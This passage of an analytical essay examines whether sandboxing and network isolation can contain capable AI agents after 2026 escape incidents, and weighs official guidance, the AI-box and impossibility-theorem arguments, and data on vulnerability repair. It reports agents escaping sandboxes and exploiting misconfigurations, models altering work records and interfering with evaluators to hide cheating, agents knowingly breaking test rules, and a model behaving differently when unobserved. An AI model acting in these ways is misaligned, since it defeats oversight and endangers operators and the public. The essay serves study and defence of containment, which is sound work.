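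OpenAI's redesign is meant to stop a job, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits. This matters as much as the limits themselves, because an agent that can reach a service with permission to edit the allowlist may in effect be able to add any destination.

### Two layers and a shared cause

Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI now gives high-risk jobs two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster of computers that the sandboxes run on. Both limit which internal and external systems a job can reach, so an agent that gets past the sandbox's rules still has to get past the cluster's.

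The benefit depends on how independent the layers are. Suppose an operator has three layers and each has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

That is one chance in 8,000. Now add a 1% chance of some shared cause that defeats all three at once:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101, or about 1%

The total risk is now about 81 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. The operator can respond in several ways:

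| Change | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01% |
| Add a fourth 5% layer that the shared cause also defeats | 1.00% |
| Halve the chance of the shared cause | 0.51% |
| Add a fourth 5% layer that the shared cause can't affect | 0.05% |

Adding another layer of the same kind reduces the risk by almost nothing, while adding one that fails for different reasons cuts it to about a twentieth. Layers might fail together because one administrator account controls them all, because they all use the same software, or because of a mistaken belief. Anthropic and Irregular both thought the test environments were offline, so neither company was checking the other's work.

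The percentages are invented, and a more capable model might raise every layer's chance of failure at once.

### Why the boundary needs testing

Diagrams and settings files show what an operator intended, but the network may not match them. Anthropic asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. In a review of its own recent tests, it found several wrong settings that models had made use of, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. OpenAI warns that gaps also appear later, when several apparently unrelated changes combine over days or weeks.

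Anthropic also wants partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first studies the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the test has no internet access, and ideally the sandbox is inside a second one. A capable model may notice weaknesses that a human tester would miss, but asking it to escape is risky. The US agencies advise using AI for such tests only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

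OpenAI has used its strongest models to attack its own boundaries. According to its October post, the models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

A test that finds no escapes provides only limited reassurance. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time, so 300 failures can't confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, 20,000 agents making one attempt each would produce about 200 escapes, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July. Anthropic similarly recommends testing at length because its partners may run an evaluation thousands of times.

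Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. In April AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, even though AISI had taken measures to prevent this. A test that checked only whether the agent could open a web page would have missed the leak.

Operators also need to test emergency shutdown before they need it, as the Australian guidance tells them to. OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs on 19 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all jobs using the family of research models involved. On 29 July they found another version of the model still running, with little traffic, and shut that down too. OpenAI is now developing tools to stop jobs across the company by type of job, agent or task.

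According to Sabin's *Forget the sandbox* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called in October for AI systems with "limits we can test". By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the July incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's own account from November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes combining sandboxing with blocking safeguards, monitoring and training models to behave well.

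### Official guidance since August

Three governments have published advice on confining agents since the incidents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was the first, in August. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the centre urged sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls. This advice is interim, and formal guidance is due to follow. The centre tells organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing technical controls, and not to rely on safety features built into the model, according to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026).

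The October guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommends a strict network allowlist where possible, and a monitored gateway for any access that an agent needs. It also advises operators to limit communication between agents to intended channels, and to strengthen containment before restarting after an incident.

The agencies advise operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The advice is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also suit companies that use such agents.

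Australia's November guidance focuses on hacking tests and similar high-risk work and does not cover agents in everyday use. It warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

The US practices are voluntary. The UK's AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on developers, but that best practice could later inform formal technical standards. The US agencies encourage companies to bring in independent auditors, and Johnson notes that critics want established security firms to do more of this work.

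OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes a stricter condition for OpenAI and other developers. They would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The goal is for this documentation to become a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, though the paper acknowledges that AI will be hard to assess as rigorously.

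## Can confinement be relied on as AI grows more capable?

Anyone making a safety case for a frontier model would have to argue that its confinement will hold, which gets harder with each improvement in the model. Some writers think the argument can't succeed for a very capable AI, because a useful AI must have some way to affect the world. Some programmers reply that a careful developer could build a sandbox with no way out. Anthropic and OpenAI treat confinement as one protection among several. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, thinks attempts to control these models are futile and wants the best AI working on defence instead.

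### Safe but useless

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who played the AI in the early box experiments, later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they accept that a perfect box is easy to build. Someone could bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. But the AI would then be "safe, but useless", because nobody could get a cure for cancer out of the box.

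They then imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, who builds the technology it invents. If no human could have invented that technology, Alice will have to carry out many steps she doesn't fully understand. In effect, the AI can then act in the world through her, even if its sandbox has no security flaws. It doesn't need to trick her into releasing it, because her job is to follow its instructions.

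Yudkowsky and Soares also think developers won't confine their AIs in practice. They argue that an AI earns more money if it can read a customer's email and browse the web, and that a company that withheld that access would lose to a more reckless one.

This prediction is about half right. Developers sell agents with wide access, but they also confine their strongest models during risky tests, and OpenAI has tightened that confinement since July.

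The best reply to the story about Alice is that some valuable outputs are hard to produce but easy to check. If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step, and nobody has to trust the AI. A new medicine is harder to check, because chemists can test it on cells and animals first but can look only for the harms they think of. The story's argument is therefore strong for the inventions Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, and much weaker for proofs. It also assumes an AI far more capable than people. Engineers can review the work of an AI that is only about as good as they are, if it doesn't produce more than they have time to read.

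### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers what looks like a proof of the pessimistic view. It builds on the halting problem, which is the problem of telling whether a program will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can do this for every program and every input, though people can still work out the answer for many particular programs.

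The theorem relies on these definitions and assumptions:

- A superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result.
- R can carry out any computation that a computer can.
- R can use at least one operation, HarmHumans(), that harms people and takes a finite time.
- Containing the machine means stopping R whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise.

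A container of this kind needs a test, Harm(R, D), that always correctly answers whether R will harm people when it runs on D. The proof shows that no such test can exist:

1. Suppose that Harm works for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then runs HarmHumans().
3. Running T harms nobody by itself, so HaltHarm harms people only if T finishes and the program reaches its second step.
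4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T finishes.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof validly shows that no monitor can stop every harmful program and also let every harmless one run. But the proof doesn't show that no box can hold a superintelligent AI.

A box can block any program it can't show to be safe, so it doesn't have to classify every program correctly or solve the halting problem. It will block some harmless programs, which makes it less useful. The concrete bunker is the extreme case because it blocks everything.

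The proof also assumes that some computations can be sealed off. In the third step, T harms nobody because, as Alfonseca and colleagues put it, a Turing machine (an idealised computer) "is isolated from the external world". HaltHarm is dangerous only because it can also use HarmHumans(), and a box is meant to take that operation away. Whether a real box succeeds depends on its flaws and connections, which the theorem doesn't cover.

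Finally, an operator has to contain one particular AI, not every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the busy beaver problem, which is to find the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No single method can solve it for every size. When they wrote, the best known program with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had managed to analyze about 40 others of that size. In 2024 an online group settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. This result is only mildly encouraging for confinement, since an AI is vastly more complicated than a five-state program.

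Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero. They point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people sensibly use their phones. They reasonably doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but that doubt isn't part of their theorem.

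### A box with no missing checks

After the July incident, readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, argued about whether a better sandbox would have been enough. One compared the agents to an expert lockpicker shut in a room full of practice locks. The reader argued that any lock can fail with enough effort, so it would be wrong to conclude that we just need a better brand of lock.

Another reader replied that a perfect sandbox is possible, even if building one is "an extremely hard problem". Locks can be picked because nobody can make metal parts that fit perfectly, the reader argued, but no law of nature puts flaws in a program. A new program can do nothing until programmers add abilities one at a time, and an attacker gets in where they have left out a check. The reader claimed that every software break-in in history exploited a missing check, apart from those that used stolen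 or guessed passwords.

Disconnecting the machine makes confinement easier because it then depends on far fewer checks. Several readers wanted developers to test unrestricted hacking ability only behind an air gap, with copies of the necessary packages inside. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the sandboxed agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". There is a precedent in nuclear power. One reader quoted a statement that safety computers at operating plants have no external communications.

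The weakness in this view is that a perfect sandbox and a nearly perfect one look the same from outside. A missing check is easy to name after an attack, but an operator needs to know about it beforehand. Anthropic's published list of flaws found by its models includes one in runc, the container program, and a high-severity one in Firecracker, virtual-machine software whose engineers had left out almost everything they could. These finds also give the optimists some support, since the makers can now add the checks that an AI found missing. But sandboxes and networks keep changing, so a set-up with no flaws may have some a few months later.

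Leaving out passwords also leaves out a lot, including much of what happened at Hugging Face.

An air gap avoids most of these problems during a test, but it helps little with the products that developers sell. A nuclear plant's safety computers can stay offline because they do the same job for years. One reader who used chatbots as research assistants pointed out that they needed to be able to search the web. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

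### One layer among several

Besides the need to check its network settings, Anthropic concluded from its incidents that secure infrastructure is "only one of several necessary layers" and that Claude should behave appropriately when the other layers fail. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* similarly concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". OpenAI wants overlapping, independent controls that prevent attacks, detect them and limit the damage, so that agents would have to get past all of them at once.

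This approach is attractive because nobody has to know in advance which barrier has the flaw. The July test was close to a trial of confinement alone, because OpenAI had switched off other protections. OpenAI later ran its products' automatic reviewer on records from the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Training an AI to behave well has a further advantage over the other layers, because that training still influences what the AI does after it gets out, when the sandbox and firewall no longer confine it.

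The main difficulty is that a more capable AI may weaken every layer at the same time. In the earlier invented example, three independent layers each fail 5% of the time, so all three fail together once in 8,000 attempts. If a stronger model raises each layer's failure rate to 20%, all three fail together once in 125 attempts, which is 64 times as often. With a single layer, the risk would rise only fourfold. Three layers are still much safer than one, but their good record with the old model is weak evidence of how well they will confine the new one.

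Agents may also attack the systems that monitor them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to hide cheating by erasing or altering records of their work, or by interfering with the system that evaluated them. The models described these attempts very openly in their written reasoning, which helps a monitor that reads it. Monitors would lose this help if future models stopped writing such plans down.

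Good behaviour is also difficult to test. Anthropic's checks before release did not predict misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It calls building tests that predict behaviour in real use an open research problem. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, so a tester's findings can depend on how they ask. Nobody can yet read a model's dispositions the way an operator can read a firewall's rules. Anthropic's approach is the most sensible way to run a risky test today, but developers know least about the strength of its last layer, the model's own good behaviour.

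### Securing everyone else

In his August 2026 essay *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier compares modern AI to a genie that grants wishes in ways nobody wanted. People can never specify a goal completely, so there will always be some risk of this. He also argues that OpenAI's models are nothing special, since cheaper models can match them with better software built around them. He cites the Czech company Aisle, which reproduced Mythos's flaw-finding results this way. Anyone can download Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and run it without restrictions. In his view, the leading American companies are at most a few months ahead.

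Schneier concludes that attempts to control AI are "all futile", including limits on who may use a model, export controls, refusals to answer certain questions, kill switches and pauses in research. Most of these measures apply only within one country and don't affect models that people run on their own computers. Restrictions can also leave defenders worse equipped, as when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack. He adds that if AI writes most software, newer models will attack code that older models wrote, so defenders need the most capable models available. He wants the US government to make clear that it won't ban models with strong cyber skills.

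His list does not include sandboxes or network isolation. Under his argument, an operator may still gain something by confining its own agents, but the argument implies that this protects other people only from those agents, while somebody else runs a similar model unconfined.

Schneier, writing before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, suggested that the model took the easier path because it didn't understand the difference between solving the test and stealing the answers. That now looks wrong, because Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents generally understood they were breaking the rules. If so, more careful wording would help even less than the comparison with a genie suggests, which makes Schneier's case for stronger defences somewhat better.

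A good reply to Schneier is that even a few months' delay can be very useful. AISI thinks downloadable models take four to seven months to catch up with a new model. If developers confine the new model until then but let software makers use it under supervision, the makers can look for flaws before attackers have a model as good. Anthropic has been trying something like this since April with Project Glasswing, which gives chosen companies and security researchers access to its Mythos models. But the delay helps only if people repair the flaws in time.

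### Flaws found, exploited and fixed

The number of known flaws has grown very quickly. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Researchers found most of them with AI's help, according to VulnCheck, as cited in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). Part of the rise comes from better record-keeping. In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* explained that two large catalogues had been adding old flaws.

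Attackers exploit very few of these flaws, and so far attacks have not increased as much as discoveries. Cornelißen cites VulnCheck's figure of about 1.4%, which would be roughly 1,400 out of 100,000. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that the share had fallen from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had also exploited only 14, or 1.3%, of the 1,061 flaws found with AI that VulnCheck examined.

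That is good news for Schneier's approach, but if the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number exploited doubles too. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports a separate count by Google's researchers, who found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. Evidence of an attack often appears long after a flaw becomes public, so the figures for recent flaws will probably rise.

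The 1.4% also reflects which flaws criminals choose to use, which is different from the risk in confinement. Criminals ignore most flaws because they already have enough ways to make money. An agent confined to a sandbox needs a flaw in one of the few services it can reach, so it may use one that no criminal has bothered with.

Repair is the weaker part of the record. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) tracks what happens to flaws that its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. These were the figures on 2 November:

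| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models proposed a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Somebody reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, without the outside firms' check.

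Anthropic's ledger, a public register of individual findings, gives a less favourable count. It marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that maintainers had received, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the review behind this count, adds that Anthropic's total grew by almost 12,000 in two months, while the number marked fixed grew by 15.

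Cornelißen (2026) compared the two sources in *Glasswing* and found that the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck counted only the flaws labelled "fixed" in the ledger. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, so both understate the project's effect. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. But even on the higher count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

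### Can repair outpace discovery?

A flaw remains dangerous until someone has found it, checked it, and written and installed a fix. AI has made finding flaws much faster. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one benchmark at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But the company says it remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check what its models find.

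Sending unchecked reports leaves maintainers to do the checking. Poireault writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low-severity flaws. We therefore can't assume that the outside firms' 94% confirmation rate applies to every report a maintainer receives.

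Repair goes better where there are enough people to do it. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. On a much smaller scale, Cornelißen runs a project that uses AI to search open-source software and checks every result before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported. He is describing his own work, and 120 flaws are far easier to handle than 5,000, but the result suggests that the number of flaws fixed depends more on careful checking than on the search.

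Installing patches adds another delay. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the credit-rating company Moody's found in October that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting. The Next Web reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. These two periods may start at different moments, so subtracting one from the other could be misleading. The US cyber agency CISA now recommends patching the most urgent flaws within three days.

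A published fix can help attackers by showing them which part of a program has changed, so they can work backwards to the flaw. Greig reports that Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to do this, because it is easier than finding new flaws. A faster supply of fixes therefore endangers anyone who installs them late.

Open-source projects are not fixing flaws as fast as they are found. Some large companies may be doing better, but most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. AI could change this if it became as good at checking reports and writing fixes as it is at finding flaws. Millions of organisations would still have to install the updates, and getting them to do so is a much older problem.

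### Where the positions part

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with the people building more secure confinement largely about whether an AI needs outside connections to do useful work. That depends on the work, since a developer can run a hacking test entirely offline, but an AI can't research this morning's news that way. The builders could therefore be right about testing, and Yudkowsky and Soares about the products that follow. In that case, an air gap would protect the public while a developer studies a model, but not after the model is released.

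They also disagree about whether flaws run out. The case for a perfect sandbox depends on it, at least for small programs, and Schneier's defenders would have a much easier job if it were true of large ones. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake, and their method works here too. If two teams search a program independently, the estimated number of flaws is:

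(flaws the first team found × flaws the second team found) ÷ flaws both teams found

If two teams each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, the estimated total is 200, so the teams have already found most of them. If only five are the same, the estimated total is 2,000.

VulnCheck found that duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, over a fifth of all entries. If other people also found these flaws, the supply of easily found flaws may be shrinking. But some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's models reported twice. Similar models also tend to find the same flaws, which makes the supply look smaller than it is. Until a flaw is repaired, attackers can find it if other defenders can.

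The supply of findable flaws also depends on which model is searching. The jump from under 20% to over 85% on the benchmark means that newer models find flaws that older ones missed. A program that seems clean after one model has searched it may still have flaws that a newer model can find.

Schneier's position depends most on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. Software makers can search their own code before they release it, and one fix can protect every customer. Attackers need only one flaw and don't have to write a careful report about it, while volunteers are struggling to deal with 5,000 others. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's reviews, thinks giving defenders the strongest models is more likely to help them than to help attackers. The low rate of exploitation so far is consistent with that, but slow repairs leave many flaws open if attackers start exploiting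 more of them.

An operator confining an AI is in a better position than most defenders. It knows exactly which few services the agent can reach, can have a strong model search them for flaws beforehand, and can install a fix the same day. But the agent may be the strongest model the operator has. In that case, any earlier model that searched those services was probably weaker, and the operator can get an equally good search only by asking the new model to look for flaws in its own confinement.
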